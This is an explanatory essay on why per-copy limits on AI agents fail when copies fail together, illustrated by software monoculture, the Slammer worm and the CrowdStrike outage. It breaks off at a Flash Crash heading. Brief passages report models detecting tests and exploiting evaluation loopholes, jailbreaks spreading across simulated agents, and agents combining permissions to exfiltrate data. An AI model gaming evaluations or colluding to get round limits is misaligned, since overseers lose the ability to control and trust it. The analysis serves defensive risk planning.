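# Per-instance limits and correlated failure across many copies of one AI model

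## What a limit on each copy bounds, and what correlation changes

Operators of AI systems usually run many copies of one model at once. A company that trains a language model serves it to thousands of customers, and a customer may run hundreds of agents, which are programs in which the model plans its own steps and uses tools such as a browser or a command line. Each running deployment is an instance, or copy, and all the instances of one model at one time are its fleet. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can duplicate software cheaply, so the cost of training one system can be spread across millions of instances. They expect a small number of similar models to power many of the agents in use if current trends continue.

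Operators use per-instance limits to keep a faulty copy from doing much damage. These limits cap what one copy can spend, how fast it can act or what it can reach, regardless of what the other copies are doing. A fleet-wide limit applies to all the copies combined.

A common argument about AI safety relies heavily on per-instance limits. Developers train and test models with imperfect measures, such as human raters' approval or automatic checks on code, and a model can score well on these without doing what the developers wanted. An exploit is an input or strategy that makes a system do what its designers did not intend, whether an attacker or the system itself finds it. Developers repair exploits once they come to light, and the time between an exploit's first use and its repair is the correction lag. The limits on each copy are supposed to keep the harm small during this lag. If they do,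 imperfect measures are tolerable, because each mistake does little harm and developers learn from it.

The premise about measures is well supported. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. Some exploits will therefore appear only in use, when limits are the main protection left. The step from small harm per copy to small harm in total is weaker. Copies of a model share the same weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), so they are unlikely to fail independently, and an exploit that works on one will tend to work on the rest. It may not work on all of them, because copies receive different instructions and many models choose their words partly at random.

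### How operators limit a single copy

The simplest device is an account quota. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, documentation for organisations that build on Claude models, lists monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers. Once an organisation reaches its cap, Anthropic rejects further requests until the next month or until the organisation gets a higher limit. Other quotas cap requests and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per minute, and a "ramp limit" caps how quickly usage can grow above its recent peak. Mistral AI's *Usage limits* describes a similar monthly cap for each workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account.

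Such a quota is fleet-wide for the customer, because all of the customer's agents draw on it, but for the model's developer it is closer to a per-instance limit, because it covers only one account among many. If an exploit made agents at 1,000 organisations on the highest standard tier use tokens as fast as they could, the bills could reach $200 million in a month without any organisation exceeding its cap.

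The same issue arises within a single company. Companies can route their programmers' use of Claude through a gateway, a server that by default holds one credential for everybody, and Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* explains how to cap each programmer's spending. An administrator might allow everyone $500 a month and hold contractors to $100 a day. Anthropic warns that without such caps one runaway fleet of agents could spend the organisation's entire commitment. But the organisation-wide setting is a default for each seat, "not a shared pool", so a thousand programmers capped at $500 a month can still spend $500,000 a month between them. *Account settings*, from Ellipsis, a platform for running agents, describes limits on each session, each developer and the whole account. A paid request starts only when every applicable limit has room, and the account limit covers that customer's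 whole fleet.

Spending is only part of what an agent can do. Teaching slides from UT Austin divide an agent's permissions into two settings, what it can access and when it must ask a human. Anthropic offers a sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code, in which the operator defines the directories and network addresses the agent can reach. These permissions largely determine the blast radius, which is what one failure can damage. Kang (2025), an architect at Amazon Web Services, describes it as the maximum impact of a system failure. A spending cap is a poor substitute for permissions because an agent with write access to a database can delete it for a few cents' worth of tokens.

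Cloud engineers also divide the servers themselves into cells. Each cell is a complete working version of the service that shares no state with the others, and a thin routing layer sends each customer to one cell. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cells to the bulkheads that keep a breach in a ship's hull from flooding the whole ship. If one of ten cells fails, 90% of requests are unaffected. AWS recommends cells to limit the damage from bad software updates and from "poison pill" requests, which trigger a particular fault in any server that handles them.

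The 90% figure holds only if just one cell fails. If engineers install a faulty update in all ten cells at the same time, the isolation between cells protects no one, so AWS's *Cell deployment* advises releasing changes in waves of one or a few cells and rolling back at the first sign of trouble. Poison pills, requests that take down the cell that receives them, are harder to stagger. If customers in all ten cells send the same one, all ten go down. Growth adds to the exposure. AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* recommends expanding by adding components, which keeps the load on each bounded while the total rises.

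A circuit breaker halts activity automatically. In the software version that *Circuit Breaker* describes, a programmer wraps calls to a service in a small object that monitors them for failures. When failures reach a threshold, the breaker trips, and further calls return an error without reaching the service. A breaker reacts only to what its designer defined as a failure, so an exploit whose results look like success will not trip it. A breaker on each copy also counts only that copy's failures. If 10,000 copies each have a breaker that trips after five failures, the fleet can make 50,000 failed calls before the last breaker trips, whereas one breaker with a shared counter could stop the fleet after the first few dozen.

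### The arithmetic of many capped copies

Suppose an operator runs N copies and caps the loss from each at c dollars a day. Each copy fails on a given day with probability p, and a copy that fails loses the whole of its cap. The expected loss for the fleet is then Npc a day. This holds whether the copies fail independently or all together, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages in both cases. The most the fleet can lose in a day is Nc, and correlation does not move that figure either. It changes the variance, the usual measure of how far single days stray from the average:

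Variance = c²Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two copies. It is 0 when they fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. The formula is the sum of a variance, c²p(1−p), for each of the N copies and a covariance, ρc²p(1−p), for each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs of copies. A large fleet has far more pairs than copies, so the covariances can make up most of the total variance even when ρ is small.

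With N = 10,000, c = $1,000 and p = 0.001, an average of ten copies fail each day and the expected daily loss is $10,000. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation of that loss is about $3,160. A loss above $30,000 would then require more than 30 failures, which happens on fewer than one day in ten million, so an operator could budget for this fleet with confidence.

If one common cause accounts for every failure, nothing goes wrong on 999 days out of 1,000. On the remaining day, which comes about once every two years and nine months, all 10,000 copies fail and the loss is $10 million. The expected loss is still $10,000 a day, though no single day's loss is close to that amount.

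Most real fleets will lie somewhere between full independence and perfect correlation. A convenient measure is the effective number of independent copies, which is the number of independent instances whose average would vary as much as the fleet's average. For N copies with pairwise correlation ρ, it equals N / [1 + (N−1)ρ].

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of independent copies | Standard deviation of daily loss |
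|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | $3,160 |
| 0.001 | 909 | $10,500 |
| 0.01 | 99 | $31,800 |
| 0.1 | 10 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 1 | $316,000 |

At ρ = 0.1, the fleet varies like about ten independent copies, each with a cap of $1 million. Adding more copies does not help, because the effective number of independent copies cannot exceed 1/ρ. Doubling this fleet to 20,000 copies doubles the ceiling on the loss but leaves the effective number at about ten.

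### When only part of the risk is shared

Reliability engineers met this problem long before language models existed, in plants that depend on spare equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe CCFs as multiple failures with a shared cause and stress that they can defeat redundancy. The nuclear industry developed much of the method for analyzing them, starting with a 1975 reactor safety study.

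The simplest tool is the beta-factor model. Engineers split each component's failure probability, p, into βp, the probability of a shared failure that disables every component at once, and (1−β)p, the probability that the component fails on its own. A plant might have two pumps but need only one, with each pump out on one day in 1,000 (p = 0.001). If the pumps fail independently, both are out on one day in a million. If β is 0.1, both are out on about one day in 10,000, a hundred times as often, even though each pump is as reliable as before.

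With β = 0.1, the fleet of 10,000 copies has a $10 million day about once in 10,000 days, or once in 27 years. On all other days, about nine copies fail and the loss is around $9,000, varying only narrowly, as it would if all failures were independent. There is about a 96% chance that a whole year passes without the common event, and an operator who examined that year's records would find no worrying correlation. A clean record over a year or two is therefore weak evidence that β is small.

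Engineers respond by looking directly for coupling factors, which are shared design, hardware, installation, maintenance and environment. Copies of one AI model share most of these by construction. They may still differ in their instructions, tools and users, and an exploit that depends on one operator's instructions will affect only that operator's copies. The beta-factor model cannot represent such partial failures because its shared event disables every component. More elaborate versions assign separate probabilities to two components failing together, to three, and so on.

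Because failures can be partial, the correlation alone doesn't determine how large the loss on a bad day will be. When p is small, a beta factor of 0.1 produces a correlation of almost exactly 0.1. A fleet in which nothing fails on 99 days out of 100, and each copy has a one-in-ten chance of failing on the hundredth, has almost the same correlation. Both fleets have an expected loss of $10,000 a day and a standard deviation of about $100,000. But the first loses $10 million about once every 27 years, while the second loses about $1 million every three or four months. An operator would prepare for these differently, and so would need to know how many copies one event can affect as well as ρ.

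### The correction lag

These figures cover a single day. An exploit keeps working until it is fixed, so failures are correlated over time as well as across copies. If each of N copies can lose c a day and the fix takes T days to arrive, the maximum loss is NcT. For the example fleet, a week's lag raises the maximum from $10 million to $70 million. The daily failure probability of 0.001 was for a fleet in which exploits were rare. Once a working exploit is circulating, the probability may be close to one until the fix arrives.

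Caps over longer periods can limit this growth, whereas a daily cap alone lets a faulty copy resume spending every midnight. Anthropic's gateway enforces daily, weekly and monthly caps separately, and blocks a programmer who exceeds any of them. If each copy in the example had a monthly cap of $5,000 as well as its daily cap of $1,000, the fleet would reach its ceiling of $50 million on the fifth day and spend nothing more that month.

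The lag includes the time it takes to notice the harm, trace it to the exploit, write a repair and get the repair to every copy. A small cap on each copy can make the harm take longer to notice, because a loss of a few dollars on each of several thousand accounts may look like noise to each account holder. Only someone who adds up the losses across accounts will see the harm.

### Three ways in which limits on each copy fall short

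In the arithmetic so far, every limit holds and each copy loses no more than its operator accepted, but these capped losses add up to a large total because N is large.

Harm can also grow faster than the number of failures when a shared resource runs out. Suppose agents must send risky actions to a team of human reviewers who can check 5,000 a day, and each agent may submit at most 20. If ten agents are faulty, they add 200 requests, which the team can handle. If all 10,000 agents go wrong on one day, they submit 200,000 requests and the team cannot check 195,000 of them, even though no agent has exceeded its limit. Software services also fail this way. *Pattern: Circuit Breaker* explains that a program waiting for an unresponsive service ties up its threads (the slots in which it handles work). When these run out, the program can no longer answer other requests, so the failure spreads to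 services that had no fault.

When agents share a resource, even the expected harm depends on correlation. If the ten failures a day are independent, practically no requests go unchecked on any day, but if all the agents fail together once in 1,000 days, an average of 195 requests a day go unchecked. Correlation leaves the average harm unchanged only if the harm from each failure does not depend on what the other agents do.

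The remaining weakness of per-copy limits is that copies can combine what each is allowed to do. An operator may let each agent send one megabyte of data a day to outside addresses because a megabyte is not worth stealing. Ten thousand agents can then send ten gigabytes a day, which may be the whole customer database. Permissions combine as well. If an agent that can read confidential files but not send email shares a folder with one that can send email but not access the files, together they can get the files out. Hammond and colleagues describe a broader risk that groups of agents will combine or collude to develop dangerous capabilities that nobody could ascribe to any single agent. In such cases c limits the number of megabytes or attempts per copy, and adding up those limits does not give a limit on the harm.

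### When a hard cap is enough

Defenders of per-instance limits can answer much of this by pointing out that a hard cap on each copy also caps the fleet's total loss, whatever the correlation, so an operator can choose c with N in mind. If it runs 10,000 copies and can afford to lose at most $1 million in a day, it should set c at $100. If it expects to take a week to correct a failure, it should divide by seven and set c at about $14, so that the week's losses stay within $1 million. The operator then doesn't need to estimate ρ or β, which are both hard to estimate. In some settings this approach is right, and the mistake in the earlier example was choosing $1,000 without working out the total for the fleet.

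The reply holds if the harm is additive, the operator knows N, and the cap works. Harm is not additive in the cases of the reviewers and the customer database. An operator knows how many copies it runs, but the exploit also works on other operators' copies of the same model. If 200 operators each keep their own ceiling at $1 million, the joint ceiling is $200 million, and no single operator can lower it. Insurers face the same build-up across their policies and call it accumulation.

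Spending can also exceed a cap. Anthropic's gateway looks up a programmer's spending in a database before each request. If the database does not respond within two seconds, the request goes ahead by default, so that a database fault does not become an outage for everyone. Administrators can choose to block such requests instead. The gateway adds the cost of a request only after the response, so requests already under way when a programmer crosses the cap still finish, and an agent that starts many at once can overshoot. In Anthropic's public service, a spending limit on an organisation's default workspace may not cover some kinds of use, although the limit on the whole organisation does. Most of these gaps are small, but under the default setting a database fault removes every programmer's cap at the same moment. The caps then share a common cause of failure, and Nc is no longer an upper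 bound.

A very low cap, such as $14 a day, may stop agents from doing the work the operator runs them for. A fleet-wide limit often works better, because the operator can allow each copy $1,000 on the days when it needs that much and stop the whole fleet when total spending reaches $1 million. The drawbacks are that the halt stops healthy copies along with faulty ones, an attacker may trigger it on purpose, and the whole fleet comes to depend on the counter that adds up its spending. Using both limits makes sense for most operators, because the cap on each copy keeps one runaway agent from using up the shared budget, and the fleet-wide limit bounds total spending when thousands of copies run away at once.

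### Common cause, spread and interaction

Failures can become correlated through three mechanisms, and the same value of ρ may come from any of them.

A common cause is a single flaw, update or event that makes many instances fail without any contact between them. For example, a scammer might find a prompt that persuades a shop's customer-service model to issue refunds and post it on a forum, and customers might then use it in thousands of separate conversations. Isolating the conversations doesn't help, because the failure doesn't spread between them. Staggering updates helps if the flaw arrived with an update, and halting all refunds helps wherever the flaw came from.

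Spread means that the failure passes from one instance to another, for example in a message or a shared file. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment by Gu and others (2024) in which a single manipulated image set off a jailbreak, an instruction that overrides a model's safeguards. The jailbreak then spread through ordinary exchanges among up to one million simulated agents, and the number of steps it needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, 20 steps reach a million. Barriers between copies do work against spread, provided that engineers build them before the first copy fails.

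Instances can interact without sharing a flaw or exchanging messages, because each one changes the conditions the others respond to. Suppose several online shops use pricing agents, and each agent may undercut the cheapest rival by at most 10% at a time. Each cut is within the limit but gives the next agent a lower price to undercut. After 20 successive cuts of 10%, the price is about 12% of where it began. A tighter limit on each cut would only slow the fall, but a minimum price would stop it.

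Hammond and colleagues suggest several protections against correlated failures, including using a wider variety of models, monitoring agents for correlated behaviour and introducing updates gradually. Variety protects against failures with a common cause only to the extent that different models fail on different inputs, which has to be measured. It does much less to prevent failures caused by interaction between agents, because pricing agents built on five different models can undercut one another just as easily as agents built on one.

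## Identical Windows machines: the monoculture argument and the CrowdStrike update

Computer security specialists were arguing about the value of variety two decades ago, when the identical copies were computers running Microsoft Windows. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known case against uniformity. It called the Windows population a monoculture, a farming term for land planted with a single crop, which one blight can destroy. Its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the antitrust proceedings of the 1990s. The association had an interest in the paper's conclusion, though it stated that the seven authors reached it independently.

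### The argument, premise by premise

The first premise is that the machines were alike. Geer and colleagues cite an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software (the software that runs personal computers) sold in the United States in 2002. An attacker who found a flaw in one networked computer could therefore expect to find the same flaw in nearly all the others.

The second premise is that connected machines pass attacks on. In the authors' view, an attack threatens society as a whole only if its target is unique and indispensable, such as the computer that handles emergency calls, or if it cascades from one machine to the next. A country can assign its best defenders to a few unique targets, but not to millions of desktops, whose owners mostly know little about security. A worm (a program that copies itself between machines) needs little guesswork to infect its next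 target when all the targets are the same.

Spare computers with the same flaw don't help if an attack can reach them all, as with the two pumps that share a cause of failure.

Patching does not solve the problem either, according to the report, because many owners never install the patches. In 2003, Microsoft was issuing a mandatory patch about every six days. Home users often did not understand the patches, and operators of critical systems were afraid to install them without long tests. Known flaws therefore accumulated in machines still in use.

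The authors concluded from these premises that securing machines one at a time does not secure the population, and that only diversification will. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government, and claimed that this would remove the monoculture risk. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces and offer Office on rival systems, so that customers could leave Windows more easily. They saw little value in splitting Microsoft in two, because that would leave two monopolies.

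### Slammer

One of their examples of a cascade was Slammer, also called Sapphire, a worm that began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It used a flaw in two Microsoft database products, SQL Server and MSDE 2000. The worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet, the unit in which the internet carries data. An infected machine sent this packet to one random address after another without waiting for replies, so only its connection speed limited how fast it could send copies.

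Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Infections by Code Red, a 2001 worm, took about 37 minutes to double. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, which they treat as a lower bound because mistakes in the worm's random number generator hid some machines from their monitors.

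The worm had no destructive payload, but it caused airlines to cancel flights, took down parts of Bank of America's cash machine network, and left emergency operators in Bellevue, Washington without their data-entry terminals. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) attributes most of the disruption to traffic that filled shared links or crashed network equipment. The fastest infected machine observed sent 26,000 packets a second, and within about three minutes the worldwide total passed 55 million a second. Each machine could send as fast as its connection allowed, which was usually much faster than the link out of its site could carry.

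Many sites blocked the worm's traffic within an hour. Filtering was easy because the worm used a port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that little else depended on. The filters relieved the overloaded links, but the worm had already infected almost every machine it could before anybody could react. The correction lag was long because owners had not installed a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier.

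Slammer supports the first two premises well but casts doubt on the 50% ceiling. The worm infected only machines that ran one database product without the patch, a small part of the Windows population. Moore and colleagues estimated that an equally fast worm could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour. In the simple model of random scanning that they fitted to the outbreak, if half as many machines are vulnerable, each doubling of infections takes twice as long, about 17 seconds. If we ignore the congestion it caused, the worm would then have needed a little over four minutes to infect half the original number of machines, compared with a little over two minutes for the full number. A ceiling on market share would thus have halved the number of victims without giving anyone time to intervene.

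### Replies to the monoculture argument

Critics first objected that variety is expensive. Bruce Schneier, one of the seven authors in 2003, set out several weaknesses in the monoculture argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). An organisation that runs two operating systems needs people who understand both, which nearly doubles the cost. One system locked down by experts is also much safer than two configured by less expert staff.

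Another reply is that identical machines are easier to repair. Their owner has one set of flaws to follow, and can test a patch once and install it everywhere. *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003), from the industry analyst firm RedMonk, accepts that a mixed environment may be less exposed to a single catastrophic failure. But patching and careful configuration also reduce that risk, and staff who add a second system must watch for vulnerabilities in both. Slammer shows how much this reply depends on patches reaching the machines. If the supplier installs patches automatically, few machines stay unpatched, but a single mistake by the supplier can then reach every customer.

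The number of alternatives is also small. The internet engineer Scott Bradner (2004) calculated that an organisation using operating systems from ten vendors who shared no code would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from one flaw, but he pointed out that nobody could find more than about three vendors. Schneier compares software to potatoes, whose resistance to disease comes from hundreds of varieties, and concludes that two products are little better than one. Bradner's 10% also depends on the vendors' products failing separately, but even programs written independently can fail on the same inputs.

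Suppose an organisation has 10,000 machines and each product it uses suffers one serious exploit a year. With a single product, all 10,000 machines fail once a year. If the machines are split evenly between two products, each product's 5,000 machines fail once a year. The expected number of machine failures is the same, but an organisation that fears an outage benefits because only half its machines fail at once, unless both exploits arrive together.

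An organisation that fears a break-in may be worse off with two products than with one. Schneier argues that a network is mostly as secure as its weakest component, because an attacker who controls one machine can use it to reach the rest. By that reasoning, if each product has one exploit a year, an organisation that runs both gives attackers two ways in each year instead of one.

However, the rate of one exploit per product may not stay fixed. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a blog on technology policy, describes a "monoculture penalty" with two parts: attackers prefer common products because they offer more victims, and infections of common products spread faster because more attempts succeed. If a product with half the market attracts fewer attackers, two such products together might suffer fewer exploits than the calculation assumes. Geer himself later wrote in ACM Queue that whether identical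 computers help or harm security is both a valid and a baffling question.

### Identical programs with different memory layouts

The US Air Force decided that all its new desktops should run virtually the same software, and it asked for advice. A group of experts met in October 2007. Fred Schneider wrote up the findings with Ken Birman, his colleague at Cornell University, and presented them in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008). They concluded that the effect of a monoculture depends on the kind of attack.

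Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how machines are set up. A monoculture defends against these because experts can prepare one configuration carefully, whereas in a varied fleet some machine will almost certainly have a mistake. Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself, and a monoculture makes these attacks worse. Trust attacks start from one compromised machine and exploit its trusted access to neighbouring machines. Variety helps the attacker here because machines with different flaws offer more places to start.

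The group advised the Air Force to go ahead with identical desktops because it thought configuration attacks were probably the most common, though it had no data to confirm this. It also warned that attackers would switch to technology attacks once the easier configuration attacks stopped working, and recommended artificial diversity as the defence. Birman and Schneider (2009) repeated the conclusion for a wider audience in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, arguing that the usual warning about monocultures oversimplifies and that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence.

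Artificial diversity makes copies of a program differ in ways that matter to an attacker but not to a user. The most common method is to randomise where each copy keeps things in memory. This method addresses flaws like the buffer overflow that Slammer used. In a typical buffer overflow, a program reserves a fixed amount of memory for an incoming message, then copies in a longer message without checking its length. The excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which often includes the return address, the location of the instruction the processor runs next when the current task ends. The attacker writes the message so that the excess replaces the return address with the address of instructions the attacker wants to run. On identical machines those instructions can sit at the same address, so the attacker can work out the address once and use it on every machine.

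With randomisation, the operating system loads the program's code and data at different positions on each machine. The program still works, but the attacker's number points to the wrong place on most machines. The processor tries to run whatever is there and soon fails. Angelos Keromytis, a Columbia University researcher who spoke at the workshop, reported that attacks typically stop after two to four instructions.

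Suppose the operating system chooses at random among 256 positions. If an attacker sends one message to each of 75,000 vulnerable machines, the exploit takes over about 290 of them, and the program crashes on the other 74,700. Randomisation prevents nearly all the takeovers, but every machine still loses the service. As Schneider pointed out, the method turns breaches of integrity or confidentiality into outages, so it does not help users who need the system to stay up.

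An attacker can defeat randomisation by guessing repeatedly if the program restarts after each crash. With 256 possible positions, this takes 256 attempts on average if the machine picks a new layout each time, and about half as many if it keeps the old one. The attacker may also learn the layout, for example from the record a crashed program leaves behind. Hovav Shacham of UC San Diego presented successful attacks on one family of these schemes at the workshop. Randomisation does not cover programs in interpreted languages, which run through another program, and it does not stop attacks that use a feature as designed. It also leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, so a mistake in what the program is supposed to do survives in every copy.

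### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike is a security company whose product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each customer's machine to look for signs of attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the machine. Security products run code there so that they can see all activity, start before most malicious programs and resist attempts to switch them off. But code in the kernel cannot fail and restart as an ordinary application can, as Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains, so Windows stops when that code fails.

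CrowdStrike updates Falcon by releasing new versions of the sensor program and, between releases, by sending out small data files called Rapid Response Content. These files contain new attack patterns that the existing sensor matches against activity on the machine. CrowdStrike classes them as configuration data rather than code.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to version 7.11 of the sensor, released in February 2024. This version introduced a template for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the tests and the first files sent to customers had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value.

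On 19 July CrowdStrike released a new version of the file, Channel File 291, in which the 21st field held an actual pattern. A checking program approved the file because the program was also written for a sensor that supplied 21 values. When the sensor next examined this kind of activity, it tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and went past the end of the list into memory it was not allowed to read. The sensor did not check for this, and because the fault occurred in the kernel, the whole machine crashed.

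The flaw had been in the sensor for almost five months. In that time the template passed a stress test, and CrowdStrike sent out four sets of patterns for it without trouble. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that identical machines have no shared flaw that could make them fail together.

Artificial diversity could not have prevented the crash. CrowdStrike and Microsoft each published a crash record from an affected machine. The sensor's kernel driver had loaded at different memory addresses on the two machines, but both crashed at the same instruction in it. Both were running the same faulty logic, so its location in memory made no difference.

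Customers could control when they installed new sensor releases, but not when they received the faulty update. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a customer could choose, for each part of its fleet, whether to install the latest version of the sensor, the one before it, or the one before that. A cautious customer could therefore update a few unimportant machines first. The faulty update was Rapid Response Content, which went to all online machines regardless of these settings because its purpose was to respond quickly to new attacks. Keeping to an older sensor would have helped only customers whose version predated 7.11.

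The file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That averages about 109,000 affected machines for each minute the file was live. Slammer, the fastest worm in history when it appeared, infected fewer than 8,000 machines a minute over its first ten minutes, based on the lower bound for the number of victims.

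The disruption was out of proportion to the percentage of machines affected. Insurance Journal (2024) reported grounded flights, broadcasters off the air and customers unable to use healthcare or banking services. Microsoft attributed this to CrowdStrike's use by enterprises that run critical services. This is a problem for the 2003 proposal, which set its ceiling by operating system market share, because a security product on fewer than one in a hundred Windows machines was enough to disrupt several critical industries at once. However, Mac and Linux machines with Falcon did not crash, so organisations that had spread important work across different systems did get some protection.

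### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

CrowdStrike withdrew the bad file only 78 minutes after releasing it. Machines that were offline throughout that time were safe. But on the machines that received the file, the sensor had written it to disk. When one of these machines restarted, CrowdStrike's driver loaded early during startup and read the bad file again, so the machine could crash before it fetched the corrected version.

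Someone usually had to fix each machine in person. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google* describes the fix, which was to start Windows in safe mode, a reduced mode for repairs, and delete the file. The work was simple, but TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* noted that staff had to repeat it on every computer unless their organisation could automate it. If each repair took 15 minutes, repairing all 8.5 million machines would take more than two million hours. Microsoft (2024) assigned over 5,000 support engineers to help customers.

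The technicians who could do these repairs were a shared resource, like the human reviewers in the earlier example. If five of a company's laptops fail in a week, it can send a technician to each, but if all of them fail on the same morning, most must wait.

According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of Windows sensors were online again by the evening of 24 July, Pacific time, and about 99% by 29 July. These figures compare all Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed, with the number online before the update, so they don't measure how quickly the affected machines recovered. They do show that repairs took days, even though CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after little more than an hour. The T in NcT, the formula for a fleet's maximum loss, therefore has to run until each copy works again, which can be long after the supplier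 has removed the cause.

### What changed afterwards

CrowdStrike repaired the immediate fault within weeks. It added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list, and another that compares the number of fields with the number of values when engineers build the sensor. It also wrote tests in which every field holds an actual pattern rather than a wildcard. These changes prevent the same error from recurring, but they may not prevent a different one.

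The change in how the company delivers updates is more general. CrowdStrike now releases each new set of patterns in stages, much as AWS advises for cells, starting with a small test group and then moving to successively larger groups called rings. Customers can also choose when and where they receive these updates. If the first ring had held 1% of the machines that crashed, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, the update would have taken down 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. That estimate is plausible because the crashes were obvious and came quickly, but a fault that took a month to appear would pass through every ring before anyone noticed it.

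Microsoft now requires similar caution from other suppliers. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) describes new conditions for security vendors in Microsoft's partner programme. They must release updates gradually, in rings, and monitor the results. CrowdStrike said it had met the new standards. Microsoft also announced a preview of a platform that lets security products run outside the kernel. Releasing in rings reduces the number of copies that fail, and running outside the kernel should reduce the damage each failure does to the machine.

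A third measure, quick machine recovery, shortens outages by letting Microsoft send repairs to machines that cannot start, through the small recovery system that Windows keeps for such cases. Microsoft planned to release it in the summer of 2025, switched on by default for home users but left for administrators to enable on business editions. CrowdStrike's file disabled mostly business machines, so the benefit in a similar outage would depend on how many administrators had turned the tool on. The tool is also another channel that reaches many machines at once, so a faulty repair sent through it would be a new common cause of failure.

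### An exploit that spreads and a fault that arrives with an update

In both cases, identical software turned one flaw into many failures. Slammer spread from machine to machine, whereas CrowdStrike's file was a common cause that would have crashed machines even if they were isolated from one another, as long as they accepted updates.

| Measure | Effect on Slammer | Effect on the CrowdStrike file |
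|---|---|---|
| Blocking unneeded traffic between machines in advance | Prevents most of the spread | None |
| Randomised memory layout | Turns most infections into crashes | None; the machines crash anyway |
| Installing updates at once | Closes the flaw months before the attack | Exposes every machine |
| Releasing updates in rings | None on the worm; delays the patch slightly | Confines the crashes to the first ring, if someone notices them |
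| A different product on half the machines | Halves the victims, with little delay | Halves the victims |

The rows on updates conflict. An owner who installs everything immediately has the best protection against attackers and the worst against suppliers' mistakes. The timing in these two cases suggests that the conflict is usually manageable. Slammer's patch was available six months before the worm appeared, so a few days of staging would not have left users exposed to it, and even an hour of staging would probably have prevented most of the CrowdStrike outage. Staging is harder to justify when an attack is already under way, because every hour of delay leaves machines exposed. CrowdStrike had exempted Rapid Response Content from staging because it was meant for that situation, but the 19 July file was a routine release to gather data on possible new techniques.

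### What carries over to copies of an AI model

Copies of a language model share their weights, so the 2003 argument about identical Windows machines applies to them. The counterargument also applies, because a developer can test one model more thoroughly than five, and a customer whose agents are built on five different models may give an attacker five ways in.

A company that hosts a model can also change it for every customer at once. A customer who has carefully limited each agent may have no say in when that happens, much as CrowdStrike's customers could not use their staging settings to delay the faulty update. The developer can withdraw a bad version centrally, with no files to delete from millions of disks, but this does not undo actions that agents have already taken, such as making payments or deleting records. Deployment rings are harder to use with models because faults can be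 harder to detect. A crashed Windows machine stops reporting, so the supplier can count the failures, but a model with a new fault may keep returning fluent answers, which ordinary monitoring records as successes.

The comparison is weakest on how uniformly the copies behave. Every sensor that read past its list did so at the same step and for the same reason, but copies of a model behave differently depending on their instructions and context, and often by chance. Schneider noted that unpredictable timing gives parallel computer systems some diversity, which provides a limited defence against certain attacks. Differences in context may give copies of a model a similar defence.

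This variation is a weaker defence than a randomised memory layout, however. Randomisation hides a secret from the attacker, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program, which somebody may notice. A failed attempt on a language model often just produces a refusal, and the attacker can reword the request and try again. If an exploit works on 5% of attempts, trying it once on each of 10,000 copies will succeed on about 500 of them. If repeated attempts on a single copy are independent, 45 of them have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. But if an attempt fails because of a fixed feature of the copy's instructions, repeating it may never work. The variation therefore protects an operator less when it comes from chance, which an attacker can overcome by retrying, than when it comes from lasting differences between the copies.

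## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Programs that share no code can also fail together if each one responds to what the others do. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4% from the previous day when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones average fell 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value. The trading programs involved belonged to different firms and followed different strategies, but they traded in the same markets and many reacted to falling prices in similar ways.

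The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the report's summary.

### One order for 75,000 contracts

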